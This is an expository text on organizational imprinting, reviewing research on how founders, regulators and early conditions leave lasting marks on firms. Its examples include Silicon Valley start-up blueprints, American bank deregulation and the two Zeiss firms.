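Vested interests and the fear of failure explain why people keep a structure after weighing the alternatives, but often nobody weighs them. Through institutionalization, people come to take a practice for granted or value it for its own sake. The American sociologist Philip Selznick emphasized value in *Leadership in Administration* (1957), where he wrote that to institutionalize is to "infuse with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". A group may begin as a tool for some purpose and become something its members would be sorry to lose. Employees at Zeiss seem to have valued precision in this way, treating it as part of what made them Zeiss people as well as a way to sell microscopes.

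This helps explain why structures persist even when no particular person benefits from them. A clerk who has no hope of heading the insurer's archive may still feel that a company without an archive department is not a proper insurer. The same feeling can make an improvement look like a betrayal. Vested interests disappear when a few people retire, but an institutionalized practice disappears only after it loses its meaning for most of the staff. This usually takes an obvious failure, or a newcomer who asks what the department is for and gets no convincing answer.

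In "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell looked outside the organization instead, asking why organizations in the same field become so similar. They identified three pressures: governments and powerful partners impose requirements, uncertain managers copy organizations that seem successful, and professionals bring the same training to every employer. The insurer of 1925 faced all three, from its licensing official, its established rivals and its clerks.

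These pressures can keep a founding structure in place while the rest of the field expects it, but they can also remove it when expectations change. Once regulators, consultants and business schools favor insurers that give each claim to one clerk, a manager who keeps the four departments has to explain why. If firms responded fully to such pressures, old and new insurers would end up looking the same, regardless of when they were founded. DiMaggio and Powell's argument therefore supports the persistence of imprints only where the field changes slowly or where firms take their cues from a small part of it.

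In "The Pressure of the Past: Network Imprinting in Intercorporate Communities" (2003), Christopher Marquis studied the ties that companies in American cities form when they share a board member. Before air travel, directors could not easily attend meetings in distant cities, so companies drew them largely from nearby. Marquis found that cities whose business communities took shape in that period still had more local networks than cities whose communities developed later. Younger companies in the cities with older business communities also had the more local pattern, though their directors could have flown in from other cities.

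The younger companies are the most interesting part of the study because travel had never constrained them. They seem to have learned from established companies in their city what a board should look like. If so, the imprint belongs to the city's business community more than to any one firm, and it can survive the closure of every company that formed the first ties. Efficiency could also explain the pattern. A city with a long-established business community may have more experienced executives within driving distance, and clubs and banks where they meet, and a new company might choose local directors for that reason alone. Under either explanation, the pattern should weaken if enough companies moved in from elsewhere with boards already formed.

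### Shared memory

Practices and values persist only if someone remembers them, and Bryant proposes that founding teams do this together. He combines two ideas from psychology. Autobiographical memory is people's memory of their own lives, which helps them decide who they are and what they want. Transactive memory is the psychologist Daniel Wegner's term for how couples and groups share the work of remembering.

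Transactive memory takes two forms. In the differentiated form, each person remembers different things and the others know whom to ask. For example, one founder might remember the terms the first investors agreed to, and her partners know to ask her. In the integrative form, everyone remembers the same things, such as why those investors put money in. Bryant thinks researchers have focused too much on the differentiated form, which makes groups more efficient, and neglected the integrative form, which gives them common habits and a sense of belonging.

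According to Bryant, people who start a company together combine their life stories with the events of the founding. Founders often already see themselves as risk takers, and as they retell the early months to one another, they settle on a shared version of what happened and what sort of company they became as a result. Deep memories like these tend to be stable, so the values and goals tied to them last too. The memories can also narrow what people can imagine. A team that remembers being rescued by a cautious banker may struggle to picture the company taking on debt.

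Bryant infers that founders could manage this process. They can't do much about the society they start in, but they can influence which stories they tell about the company. If they remember it as a place that tried things and dropped what failed, the imprint might help it adapt. This is plausible and fits the momentum that Kelly and Amburgey found among airlines, but Bryant offers it as theory, without testing it on data of his own.

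Differentiated memory is fragile because when the one person who knows something leaves, the others know only that she knew it. Integrative memory survives any single departure, but both forms are in people's heads, and after a few decades all the founders will have left. For a founding trait to last longer than that, newcomers have to learn it.

### A small model of staff turnover

A simple model, invented here as an illustration and not fitted to any data, gives a sense of how good that learning has to be. Suppose that a fraction *d* of the staff leaves each year and that each newcomer takes over the job of someone who left. If the person who left held a certain practice, the newcomer picks it up with probability *f*. If not, the newcomer does not pick it up. Let *s* be the share of staff who hold the practice this year. Next year's share consists of the holders who stayed and the newcomers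 who learned it from holders who left:

next year's share = (1 − *d*)*s* + *dfs* = [1 − *d*(1 − *f*)]*s*

So the share is multiplied each year by 1 − *d*(1 − *f*). Suppose everyone holds the practice at the start, a fifth of the staff leaves each year (*d* = 0.2), and newcomers nearly always learn it (*f* = 0.95). The multiplier is then 0.99, and after 50 years 61 percent of the staff still hold the practice. If departures are random, the chance that a given employee from the first year is still there is about one in 70,000, so the practice can easily outlive the people who started it.

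If newcomers learn it only half the time (*f* = 0.5), the multiplier falls to 0.9, and after 10 years only 35 percent hold the practice. With learning this poor, turnover would have to fall to 2 percent a year to bring the multiplier back to 0.99, so employees would have to stay for 50 years on average. A company that wants to keep a practice would do better to train its newcomers well than to try to keep staff longer.

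The model treats *f* as fixed, so the practice always fades in the end, however slowly. In reality, a newcomer is more likely to adopt what most of her colleagues do. Suppose each newcomer watches three colleagues chosen at random and does what at least two of them do. A practice that more than half the staff follow will then spread to everyone, and one that fewer than half follow will die out. With this conformity, a practice could last indefinitely and then disappear after a single shock. If 90 of an insurer's 100 clerks handle claims by department and it merges with another insurer, none of whose 100 clerks do, the share falls to 45 percent, and the old practice will tend to die out without anyone deciding to end it.

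The value of *f* also depends on what newcomers learned before they arrived. When every insurer has four departments, experienced clerks need little training to fit in. If the other insurers change, an insurer that keeps the old structure has to train its recruits from the beginning because they no longer know the system. An imprint on one firm may fade because the rest of its industry has changed, even if the firm does nothing differently.

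Organizations also store practices outside people's memories, and the model doesn't include this. The insurer's claim form might have four signature boxes, one for each department. A new clerk who knows nothing about the founders will still send the form to each department in turn, because the payment system rejects it if a box is empty.

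## Do founders' models of organizing outlast the founders?

Founders eventually leave, and a trait that depends on them personally should then fade. To test this, researchers need to know what the founder had in mind for the company, what the current chief executive wants and what the company is like. The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies collected all three for a large group of young firms. James Baron and Michael Hannan, whose theory of structural inertia the previous section described, began the project at Stanford's business school in the 1990s. Baron told the Stanford University News Service that people often asked him for research on the transitions young companies go through, but that there was "really nothing".

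The project also comes close to the test proposed earlier for separating founders' choices from the influence of their environment, because most of the firms started in the same region within about ten years of one another.

### The firms and the interviews

In 1994 the researchers listed 676 technology firms headquartered in Silicon Valley that had at least ten employees and were no more than ten years old. The firms worked on computers, software, telecommunications, semiconductors, or medical and biological technology. The list left out foreign-owned firms and subsidiaries, which might have taken their practices from a parent company. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) reports that the researchers approached 250 of the firms and 100 took part in the first round. Later rounds raised the total to 173. The typical firm was about six years old.

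Trained students interviewed a founder for about an hour, the chief executive for about 45 minutes and the manager responsible for personnel for about 90. They asked each founder whether he or she had started the company with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and they asked the chief executive a similar question about the present. Roughly two-thirds of the founders could describe a model for managing people, and almost half described a very clear one. Some had borrowed from universities or Japanese companies. One rejected the question, saying that "models are a source of failure for start-ups" and that a company should succeed first and find its model afterward.

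The researchers had not decided in advance what to look for. When they read the transcripts, they found that the answers differed mainly in three ways.

The first was what would keep employees at the firm. Some founders hoped employees would feel something like family, which the researchers called love. One founder fondly remembered Bill Hewlett, co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, cooking hamburgers at the company picnic. Others expected people to stay for interesting work, and a few relied on money alone.

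Founders also differed in how they meant to control the work. They could rely on pressure from colleagues, the standards professionals learn in training, written procedures, or their own direct supervision.

Finally, they differed in whom they wanted to hire. Some looked for the skills to do an immediate task, some for long-term potential, and some for people who would fit in.

These options allow 36 combinations, but many answers fell into a few. In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) name five common blueprints. The table also includes close variants, which differ from one of the five on a single dimension. Its last two columns cover the 153 firms for which the researchers could classify both the founder's and the chief executive's answers.

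| Blueprint | Why people stay | What controls the work | Whom the firm hires | Founders with it | Chief executives who still had it in 1994–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Colleagues | People with the right skills | 50 | 26 |
| Commitment | Love | Colleagues | People who fit in | 21 | 15 |
| Star | Interesting work | Professional standards | People with high potential | 15 | 8 |
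| Autocracy | Money | The boss | People with the right skills | 10 | 4 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Written procedures | People with the right skills | 9 | 6 |
| None of the five | Varied | Varied | Varied | 48 | 26 |

The parts of each blueprint support one another. A founder who wants affection to keep employees at the firm has good reason to hire people who will get along, and can then trust them to monitor each other's work. The blueprints also resemble institutions that employees already know. The star model resembles a university department, and many of the scientists in such firms came from universities. The commitment model draws heavily on the legend of Hewlett-Packard.

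### How often the blueprint survived a new chief executive

In 59 of the 105 firms whose founder held one of the five blueprints (56 percent), the chief executive, whether that was the founder or a successor, held the same one. Given how common each blueprint was, about 18 percent would have matched by chance. The founding model tends to last for the first several years.

But many of those chief executives were the founders. The blueprint was the same on all three dimensions in 64.3 percent of firms where a founder was still in charge, compared with 23.6 percent of firms where somebody else was. A founder and a chief executive picked at random from the sample would agree on all three a little more than one time in ten, mostly because the engineering blueprint was so common. So founders' models outlasted founders more often than expected by chance, but most firms with a new chief executive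 had changed theirs in some respect within a few years.

Both figures have problems. Where a founder still ran the firm, the same person may have answered both questions, and people like to sound consistent. The coding may also exaggerate agreement. When an answer was unclear, the researchers assumed interesting work, control by colleagues and hiring for skills, which together make up the engineering blueprint. Two vague interviews would therefore match. But careless answers and coding mistakes would make some firms appear to have changed when they had not.

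It is also unclear whether the new chief executive brought the new blueprint. Investors who wanted written procedures and tighter control might have replaced the founder to get them, in which case the decision to change the model would have caused the founder's departure.

Hannan, Burton and Baron changed their view of which blueprints last. In *Inertia and Change in the Early Years* (1996), they reported that the star and commitment blueprints were less stable than the engineering blueprint and a "factory" blueprint, a category they later dropped. Five years later, in an analysis with more firms and the five blueprints in the table, commitment and bureaucracy looked the most stable.

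Some of this reversal probably comes from the change in definitions. Under the 1996 rules, a firm that offered interesting work and relied on written procedures counted as an engineering firm. Under the 2001 scheme, it counted as a bureaucracy if it also hired for skills. A move from engineering to bureaucracy, a common change in the later data, might therefore not have counted as a change in the earlier paper. The groups were also small. If four of the 21 commitment firms had answered differently, the group's rate of persistence would have been about the same as the engineering firms' rate.

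### Structures that outlast the model behind them

A company may keep the structure that its founder's ideas produced even after a chief executive abandons those ideas. In *The Road Taken*, Baron and colleagues found that founders' models of organizing influenced which personnel policies a firm adopted, when it adopted them and how soon it hired a full-time personnel manager.

In 1999 Baron, Hannan and Burton studied managerial intensity, roughly the number of managers and administrators a firm has for its size. As they expected, firms whose founders had a bureaucratic model ended up with more managers than firms whose founders had a commitment model. The founder's model predicted how many managers a firm had at the time of the study, but the current chief executive's model did not, even though the current chief executive had the power to hire and dismiss them.

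This is the project's best evidence that a founder's model can outlast the founder's control. Suppose the founder of a software company appoints a manager for every five engineers and gives each manager a budget and a weekly report to write. Her successor prefers informal teams, but the managers still have their posts, the engineers still expect somebody to approve their expenses, and he has a product to launch. He has probably removed none of the managers after one year, though he might have removed half of them after ten.

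The example also suggests a weakness in the evidence. If a firm's structure always takes a few years to adjust to a new leader, the founder's model would predict it better than the successor's for a while, even if the founder's influence eventually disappeared completely. Firms about six years old are too young to show whether the effect lasts for decades.

The makeup of the first staff mattered too. According to AcaWiki's *Building the iron cage*, a reader's summary of the 1999 paper, a firm that started with 25 percent more women later had about 80 percent as much management. The researchers had made no prediction about this because earlier theories disagreed. Whatever the cause, early hiring seems to have had its own lasting effect, which the founder may not have intended.

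These findings depend on founders accurately remembering their original ideas years later. Baron and his colleagues argue that if people had adjusted their stories to fit the present, chief executives' answers should match the present company better than founders' memories do, and they do not. Some founders also admitted that their first ideas had been naive, which people usually don't do when they are revising the past to fit the present. These points are reasonable but do not settle the matter, because a founder whose company is now full of managers may come to remember having planned it that way. The chief executive is describing how he would like the company to work, so his answer has less reason to match the present company. The safest test would record founders' models at the start and compare them with the company ten years later.

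### What happens when a firm drops its blueprint

If employees care about a firm's blueprint, some of them should leave when it changes. In *Labor Pains*, Baron and colleagues tested this on 101 of the firms, which had reported their annual staff turnover for up to four years between 1991 and 1995. The average was 13 percent a year. The researchers counted how many of the three dimensions differed between the founder's answers and the chief executive's, from none to three. Because a few firms had very high turnover, they worked with its square root. Their simplest equation, with turnover in percent, is:

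√turnover = 2.594 + 0.660 × (number of dimensions changed)

This gives a turnover of 2.594², or 6.7 percent a year, for a firm that had kept its founder's blueprint, and 4.574², or 20.9 percent, for one that had changed all three dimensions. Baron and colleagues calculated a gap of only 3.92 points because they squared 3 × 0.660 on its own. Squaring the whole sum gives a gap of about 14 points, so their result is stronger than they claimed. At these rates, 76 percent of employees would still be at the first firm after four years, compared with 39 percent at the second.

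The link between change and turnover weakened somewhat, but stayed strong, when the researchers controlled for each firm's size, age, industry and funding, changes of chief executive, and the blueprint the chief executive now held. The figure for each dimension fell from 0.660 to 0.523.

Staff turnover was also higher when firms changed chief executive, but most of this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for changes of blueprint. A new chief executive who kept the old blueprint seems to have driven few people away. Staff may have reacted worse when the founder changed the blueprint and stayed in charge than when a successor changed it, though this result could easily be chance. Baron and colleagues suggest that a founder who stayed reminded staff of the promises she had made and broken.

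The employees who left seem to have been mostly long-serving. The researchers did not know who had resigned, so they inferred this from how long the remaining staff had been there. For each dimension changed, the share of employees with six months' service or less was about 5 points higher, and the share with at least five years' service was 4.6 points lower, even after allowing for recent turnover. In the previous section's model of staff turnover, changing a blueprint therefore raises the rate of departure and removes the people most likely to teach newcomers the old ways.

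Turnover also varied with the type of change. Sixteen firms switched to bureaucracy from the engineering blueprint or from no recognizable blueprint, and their turnover was only moderately higher than that of firms that kept their blueprint. Some of the largest increases in turnover were at a star firm that became a bureaucracy and a firm that became an autocracy. Each of these estimates rests on one company, which may have had other troubles.

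Firms that had been bureaucratic from the start had low turnover, which surprised the researchers because Silicon Valley engineers were supposed to hate bureaucracy. One founder's first task as chief executive was to write an employee handbook, long before her small firm needed one, so people who joined knew what to expect. The engineers who left firms that became bureaucratic later may have objected less to the procedures than to getting them after being promised none.

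The main uncertainty is whether changing a firm's blueprint raised turnover or the reverse. The researchers knew that a firm's blueprint had changed but not when, so high turnover might have come first and led the chief executive to try something else. They point out that a change of chief executive seemed to affect turnover mainly through the change of blueprint, which fits their account. It also fits one in which a product fails, investors bring in a new chief executive to cut costs, and good people leave a failing company. Hannan told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2007) that firms often changed how they managed employees to save money. Some founders and chief executives described tightening control under pressure from investors when money was short.

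### Changing the blueprint and the risk of failure

The same uncertainty affects the project's best-known claim. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) compared how changing the founder's blueprint and replacing a founder with an outside chief executive affected firms' failure, stock market listing and change in financial value. They expected both to do damage, but a change of blueprint to do more, reasoning that a firm's identity depends more on how it treats its people than on who runs it. The results on failure supported them, as firms that changed their blueprint ran a higher risk of closing.

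This is better evidence for Hannan and Freeman's theory than the airlines in the previous section. An airline can start carrying cargo without changing much for its pilots, but a new blueprint changes everyone's terms of work.

Growth makes the problem hard to avoid. Hannan said that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better in larger companies, but that moving to them from a star or commitment model is dangerous. A founder who chooses the commitment model may therefore get a loyal team of thirty, then have to choose at three hundred between keeping a model that works less well and making a dangerous change. That is also when investors may want a more experienced chief executive. The 1996 paper found that firms founded on the star and commitment models replaced their founders at higher rates than others. Some founders' models thus contributed to their own departure. These firms also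 listed on the stock market at higher rates.

But a firm that is about to run out of money is more likely both to change how it manages people and to close. To separate the effect of the change from the effect of financial trouble, researchers would need firms that changed blueprint for reasons unrelated to their prospects, for instance because a chief executive died and the successor had different convictions. A sample of this size would contain very few such cases. Until someone collects more of them, the finding shows that changing the blueprint is a warning sign and that the change itself probably does harm.

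### Is the blueprint standing in for something else?

A founder's blueprint might predict what happens to a firm because it is correlated with the firm's industry, its strategy or the people it attracts. Each possibility weakens some of the project's results more than others.

The effects of the star blueprint are hard to separate from those of industry. Among firms in medical technology and research, 42.3 percent began with it, compared with 1.6 percent of all other firms, so comparing star firms with the rest is close to comparing biotechnology with computing. In their main estimates of turnover, Baron and colleagues controlled separately for manufacturing and research firms but grouped medical and biotechnology firms with computer companies, because the other differences between industries were not statistically significant. This problem is less serious for the general finding about change,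 since firms in every industry changed their blueprints.

Strategy is harder to rule out as an explanation. The 1996 paper reported that founders' models and business strategies were well matched at the founding. A company that hopes for a scientific breakthrough needs able people who can work on their own, whatever its founder thinks about managing people, so its strategy might explain both the star blueprint and the small number of managers. Strategy is not among the factors the 2001 study controlled for. However, the 1996 paper also found that the match weakened over time because the blueprints changed, which suggests that a blueprint is not merely a by-product of strategy.

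The explanation based on staff is the most interesting, because it may be part of how imprinting works. A founder who hires for fit will fill the company with people who like the way she runs it, and they will interview the next applicants. After she leaves, the model may last because of whom she chose, even if nobody consciously follows her ideas. Baron and colleagues' main result held when they controlled for occupations and the share of women in each firm's first year, among the firms that supplied this information. But they did not measure temperament or ambition, and an employee who joined for the stock options may react to a new blueprint quite differently from one who joined for the company's social life.

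What founders say in an interview can also differ from how their companies treat employees. A chief executive can describe the company as a family and still dismiss people by email. Burton and O'Reilly, who used the same project's data, separated the values leaders professed from the personnel practices firms followed, and the blueprints measure professed values. Founders' answers did predict something concrete, the number of managers, which is encouraging, but the link between what founders say and what employees experience deserves more study.

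The setting also limits how widely the results apply. Silicon Valley in the early 1990s had a severe shortage of engineers, and an unhappy one could find another job nearby. In a town with one large employer, people who disliked a new blueprint might have stayed and complained, and their complaints might have kept the founder's model in people's minds longer. The project also covers founders from roughly one period, so it can show that founders' choices matter but not how the effects of founding differ between periods. *The company they keep* (Burton, 2001) examines why founding teams hold different models, which leads back to the universities and companies where founders had worked.

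### What the first person in a job leaves behind

The habits of people other than founders can also become part of a firm's structure. In "Leaving a Legacy" (2007), Diane Burton and Christine Beckman used the Stanford firms to study executive posts such as head of finance or head of marketing. They used the term "position imprint" for the mark that the first holder leaves on a post. They found that successors tended to leave sooner when the first holder had come to the job with an unusual background.

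A start-up's first head of marketing might be a former engineer who writes the product specifications as well as the advertisements. The engineers get used to bringing her their designs. When she leaves, the company advertises for a head of marketing and hires a man who has spent fifteen years in the field. His colleagues keep bringing him designs, and both he and they conclude that he is a poor fit for the job. Nobody thinks of changing the expectation that the head of marketing checks designs, because it was never written down.

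The finding fits what happened at Zeiss, where the managers who followed Ernst Abbe inherited jobs as broad as his. It also shows a problem that is not visible in the Zeiss records, because Zeiss could train its own successors while a young company often hires from outside. But the same pattern could appear without any imprint, since a disorganized company may both appoint odd people to important posts and lose their replacements quickly. Comparing posts within one company would test this. If only the posts with unusual first holders lose people, general disorder cannot explain the losses.

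In these cases the imprint is on an individual job, and it can survive even when the founder's overall model does not. For example, a new chief executive may replace a commitment model with a bureaucracy and have the personnel department write job descriptions by asking people what they do. Those descriptions will then preserve the habits of the first people to hold the jobs.

### New firms that inherit from old ones

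People also carry models of organizing into new firms. Damon Phillips (2005) studied law firms in Silicon Valley over the half century from 1946. Lawyers there often left one firm to start another, so he could link new firms to their founders' previous firms. Founders were more likely to promote women to prominent positions if women had held leading positions at their previous firms, and less likely if women there had mostly held subordinate positions.

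A firm's old pattern can also persist in its offspring, even if the parent firm changes its ways or closes. This helps explain why an industry can keep a founding-era trait after most of its original organizations have gone, the pattern that interested Stinchcombe. Law is a good field in which to look for such inheritance because the number of women entering the profession rose sharply from the 1970s. A shortage of graduates could not explain why a firm still had few women in senior posts twenty years later.

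Phillips argues that founders take with them the routines they know, such as who gets the important clients and what counts as readiness for partnership. A lawyer who has only seen men lead large cases may choose men without noticing. But lawyers also choose where to work. Those who were already comfortable with women in charge may have joined firms that had them, and would have run their own firms the same way without learning anything there. Specialties could matter too, because a founder usually stays in her field of law, and some fields have long had more women than others. To help separate learning from choice, researchers could follow lawyers whose first job depended on something other than their own preference, such as which firms were hiring the year they graduated.

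### Leaders who are still in the room

Some former leaders influence an organization because its members keep thinking about them. Bednar and Brown, in *Organizational Ghosts* (2023), call these people organizational ghosts, former members who have come to represent the ideal version of what the organization stands for. They studied two merging organizations, each with a revered former chief executive. Neither leader was a founder, yet employees described them as having created their organizations.

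In Bednar and Brown's account, employees across much of the organization who had dealt with the leaders first had to admire and love them. After the leaders left, employees could still call them to mind because they had learned to associate particular values with them, continued practices they had started, and saw physical reminders of them around the building. Sometimes employees remembered something the leader had done, and sometimes they imagined what he would say about a current decision. Bednar and Brown found that these encounters comforted people and helped them protect the organization's ways, but also made them think less of other values, such as those of the other company in a merger.

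This is one way a model can persist after the structure around it has gone, because people can imagine a leader without that structure. It also shows that people other than founders can have this kind of influence, which agrees with the evidence from Zeiss that an organization can take on lasting traits well after it opens. Apple kept Steve Jobs's office after his death, and his successor Tim Cook has said that he thinks about him every day.

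Still, Bednar and Brown studied a merger, when ghosts were likely to appear because people fear for their organization's identity and talk about the past more than usual. A study of one merger cannot show how often companies forget admired leaders. A dead or retired leader also cannot object to what people attribute to him. Two managers who disagree about a plan can each be sure he would have taken their side, so his memory may lend authority to a decision without determining it.

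It seems to matter more whether the founder's model was built into the organization's ordinary procedures. Bednar and Brown cite Harrison Trice and Janice Beyer's (1986) comparison of two American organizations that dealt with alcoholism. Alcoholics Anonymous had built its founder's values into the way it worked, and his death barely changed its activities. At the National Council on Alcoholism, the founder's influence depended more on her successor, who diluted and confused it, and the organization fell into conflict.

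## Do structures set by a state or regulator survive the end of its rules?

Alcoholics Anonymous could carry on without its founder because members had turned his values into ordinary procedure. Governments also write procedures for organizations, and can enforce them for a century. An organization may keep a structure first set by law out of habit or to avoid a penalty, but the structure would count as an imprint only if habit were the reason.

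### Obeying a rule and keeping a habit

Suppose that in 1925 the state had required insurers to keep assessment and payment in separate departments. If the law is still in force in 1980, it is enough to explain why the invented insurer has both departments, and an insurer that opened in 1979 has them too. If the state repeals the law in 1985 and the old insurer still separates the departments in 2005, while most insurers that opened after the repeal do not, its structure is probably an imprint.

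A little algebra shows why the repeal is so useful. Let *F* be 1 if the rule was in force when a firm opened and 0 if not, and let *R* be 1 if the rule is in force now and 0 if not. Suppose the share of firms with separate departments is

share = *b* + *cR* + *mF*

Here *b* is the share that would choose the structure without any rule, *c* is the effect of having to comply, and *m* is the imprint. Before the repeal, *R* and *F* are both 1 for firms that opened under the law and both 0 for firms in a state that never had it. The groups differ by *c* + *m*, and data from before the repeal cannot separate the two effects. After the repeal, *R* is 0 everywhere, so firms that opened under the law differ from newer ones by *m* alone. Suppose 90 percent of insurers in the regulated state had separate departments before the repeal, against 30 percent elsewhere, a gap of 60 points. If 55 percent of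 the older insurers still have them twenty years after the repeal, against 30 percent of the newer ones, the imprint is 25 points and compliance accounted for the other 35.

Real repeals are harder to interpret. Firms need a few years to reorganize, so a gap soon after the repeal proves little. Auditors and lenders may still demand separate departments after the repeal. Legislators also tend to repeal a rule once firms have found ways around it. Still, a regulated organization's conduct while a rule is in force is poor evidence of what it would do without the rule, whether its staff are nurses, bank clerks or AI agents.

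A new rule can also test whether an older trait persists. If an insurer that opened in 1900 with a single department resists the 1925 law for years, it is keeping a trait from before the law.

### Civil service rules and government grants

Until the late nineteenth century, American politicians commonly gave government jobs to their supporters. In 1883 Congress passed the Pendleton Act, which introduced competitive examinations for some federal jobs, and states and cities adopted similar civil service rules over the following decades. In "The Process of Bureaucratization" (1977), Marshall Meyer and Craig Brown looked for traces of this history in the finance departments of cities, counties and states. They found that how far written rules governed a department's personnel decisions was associated with both the era when the department began and its current environment. Departments with more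 formal personnel rules tended to have more levels of hierarchy, and those with more levels tended to delegate more decisions.

Most of this evidence could reflect compliance. Meyer and Brown used data from the 1960s and 1970s, when civil service laws were still in force, so a department that opened under those laws and still gave examinations may have been obeying them. The older departments are more informative, because if they remained less formal than their neighbors long after the same laws reached them, they were keeping a habit despite pressure to drop it. Kriauciunas and Kale (2006), in *The Impact of Socialist Imprinting and Search on Resource Change*, a study of Lithuanian firms, draw a related point from Meyer and Brown's work, that organizations which never completely reorganized continued to reflect their founding conditions. This does not show that reorganization erases an imprint,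 since a government may choose to reorganize the departments that are already changing.

The link with hierarchy suggests how a rule could have effects after it ends. A city that hires by examination may appoint supervisors to run the process, and they can stay after the examinations end, just as a founder's managers can stay after the founder leaves. The law did not require the extra layer of management, so repealing the law does not remove it. Researchers could look for such effects in Georgia, which ended civil service protection for newly hired state employees in 1996, or in Florida, which did so for thousands of managers and supervisors in 2001.

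Governments also shape organizations with money, which they can withdraw more easily than a law. In Canada, the federal Opportunities for Youth program, which began in 1971, paid young people to run community projects and helped many small social service organizations start. The government ended the program in the mid-1970s, and from 1976 the province of Ontario restrained its own social spending. "Founding Characteristics, Imprinting, and Organizational Change" (1990), by David Tucker, Jitendra Singh and Agnes Meinhard, examined whether the circumstances in which Toronto's voluntary social service organizations were founded affected the changes they made later. Kriauciunas and Kale count it among the studies that have documented imprinting.

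The Toronto study examines later change, so it can show that founding conditions mattered without showing that any particular structure outlived the grants. Habit is also harder to detect after the end of a grant than after the end of a rule, because few organizations that lose a grant can keep everything else the same. An insurer freed from a law can carry on as before, but a youth center that loses its grant must close or find another funder, which will have its own demands.

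### American banks after deregulation

Banks provide a better test, because the law limited where they could do business and then stopped. For most of the twentieth century, each American state decided how far its banks could branch. Some allowed branches anywhere in the state, some allowed only a single office, and others fell in between. Congress had favored single-office banks, known as unit banks, since the 1860s. *The National Banking Acts & Narrowly Defined U.S. Commercial Banks*, a conference paper, likens the federal acts of that decade to time capsules, because they kept mid-nineteenth-century ideas about banking in force long afterward. Banks also generally could not buy banks in other states.

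The states began to lift the barriers between them in 1978, when Maine passed a law admitting out-of-state companies that owned banks. The law had no effect at first, the Cato Institute explains, because Maine would admit such a company only if its home state admitted Maine's, and no other state did so until Alaska, Massachusetts and New York in 1982. By the end of 1992 all states but Hawaii admitted out-of-state owners, and all but Arkansas, Iowa and Minnesota allowed statewide branching.

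Christopher Marquis and Zhi Huang used this change in *Acquisitions as exaptation* (2010) to study whether the law in force when a bank opened affected how many other banks it bought decades later. Their data covered about 25,000 banks between 1978 and 2001, with more than 200,000 observations, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where Huang worked. Banks that opened in states with statewide branching were over 43 percent more likely than others to make acquisitions after deregulation. If 20 in every 1,000 unit-state banks bought another bank in a given year (an invented rate), about 29 in every 1,000 from the branching states would have done so.

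Marquis and Huang's explanation is that branching had taught banks to manage distant offices. Bank of America, based in San Francisco, opened branches in Los Angeles early on. To control them, it built up a network of auditors, regular reports to headquarters, common procedures for collecting debts, a system for sorting and routing checks, and standard management practices. A bank it bought in another state would be much like a distant branch, because headquarters would again need to know whether the accounts were honest and want every office to handle checks the same way.

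They called this exaptation, a term that the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined in 1982 for a feature that evolved for one use, or for none, and later served another. Feathers, for example, may have kept dinosaurs warm before any of them could fly. Researchers should therefore look for imprinted skills as well as imprinted structures. The insurer's four departments are visible on an organization chart, but a bank's skill at supervising branches, which it owes to its founding, may not show until the bank uses it to do something new.

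This makes imprinting harder to disprove, because a researcher who notices that some banks buy others could always propose a hidden skill from the past. Marquis and Huang guard against this by predicting which banks should have had less practice managing branches. A law allowing branches did little for a bank whose managers could not easily travel to them, and banks from states with poor roads and few cities did make fewer acquisitions. So did banks from states where politics was hostile to large organizations. They measured this hostility by the number of farms per person, membership in the Grange (a farmers' organization), and votes for Progressive candidates who campaigned against big banks. These results support the idea of learned skill better than the difference between branching and unit states does on its own.

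Nobody observed the skill itself, though, and size could explain much of the pattern. A bank with forty branches usually has more money to buy other banks than a bank with one. Roads and cities would help a bank grow as well as learn. In *The Dynamics of Organizational Imprinting*, an earlier conference paper, Marquis treated resources at founding as a separate influence. He found that banks from richer states also made more acquisitions, and that the effect of branching laws remained after he controlled for present conditions.

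The states also did not choose their laws at random. In *Changing Environments and Corporate Political Activity*, Marquis linked the presence of multi-office and single-office banks in a state to whether it loosened or tightened its branching rules between 1896 and 1978. A state might have permitted branching because it already had ambitious banks, which would have later bought others under any law.

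The problem in the algebra above also applies here. A California bank that opened in 1930 was still running branches in 1985, under a law that still allowed them. Its managers may have been good at supervising distant offices mainly because they were still doing it, rather than because of the bank's founding. Banks in states that changed their branching law are the most useful for separating these explanations. New York, for instance, confined each bank's branches to one part of the state until 1976. A Buffalo bank that opened in 1920 and one that opened in 1980 faced the same law in 1985 but had started under different ones, so a lasting difference between them would be hard to attribute to current practice.

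A branching law allowed a bank to open branches but did not require it to, or say how to manage them, so Bank of America's use of auditors was its own solution to a problem that came with branching. The states did impose unit banking, which limited a bank to one office, and that structure did not last well. The United States had about 14,500 commercial banks in 1984 and about 8,300 in 2000, while the number of branches grew. Most single-office banks had apparently kept to one office because the law required it. The ban's main lasting effect seems to have been inexperience, since banks that had never been allowed to run a second office were slower to buy one.

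Marquis and Lounsbury (2007), in *Vive La Résistance*, studied what happened when large national banks bought small local ones. New banks opened afterward, particularly where the buyer came from out of town and the community had many banking professionals. Marquis and Lounsbury argue that these bankers wanted to preserve a community "logic", a shared idea of what a bank is for, against buyers who valued efficiency and geographic spread. If so, the local banking model outlived both the laws that had protected it and the banks that had followed it, because people could take it with them. But out-of-town buyers may also dismiss more local managers and annoy more local customers than nearby buyers would, which would give unemployed bankers a reason to open a bank and a source of customers, whether or not they cared about preserving the old model.

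### The two Zeiss firms

Banking deregulation removed a few rules and left the rest of American business as it was, whereas Eastern Europe replaced nearly all its rules twice, when socialism began and when it ended. The optical firm Zeiss split at the end of the Second World War, and only its East German half went through these changes.

The staff whom the American army took west built their new firm at Oberkochen in West Germany. In Jena, the Soviet authorities removed most of the factory's equipment, and in 1948 the firm became state property. It had to meet the state's production targets and could not freely choose its suppliers. "Did Socialism Fail to Innovate?" (2000), by Bruce Kogut of the Wharton School and Udo Zander of the Stockholm School of Economics, compares the two firms. Knowledge at Wharton's summary of the research, *Did Socialism Fail to Innovate*, describes the Germany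 of 1950 to 1990 as a laboratory for natural experiments, in which historical events create the comparison groups that a scientist would otherwise have to assign.

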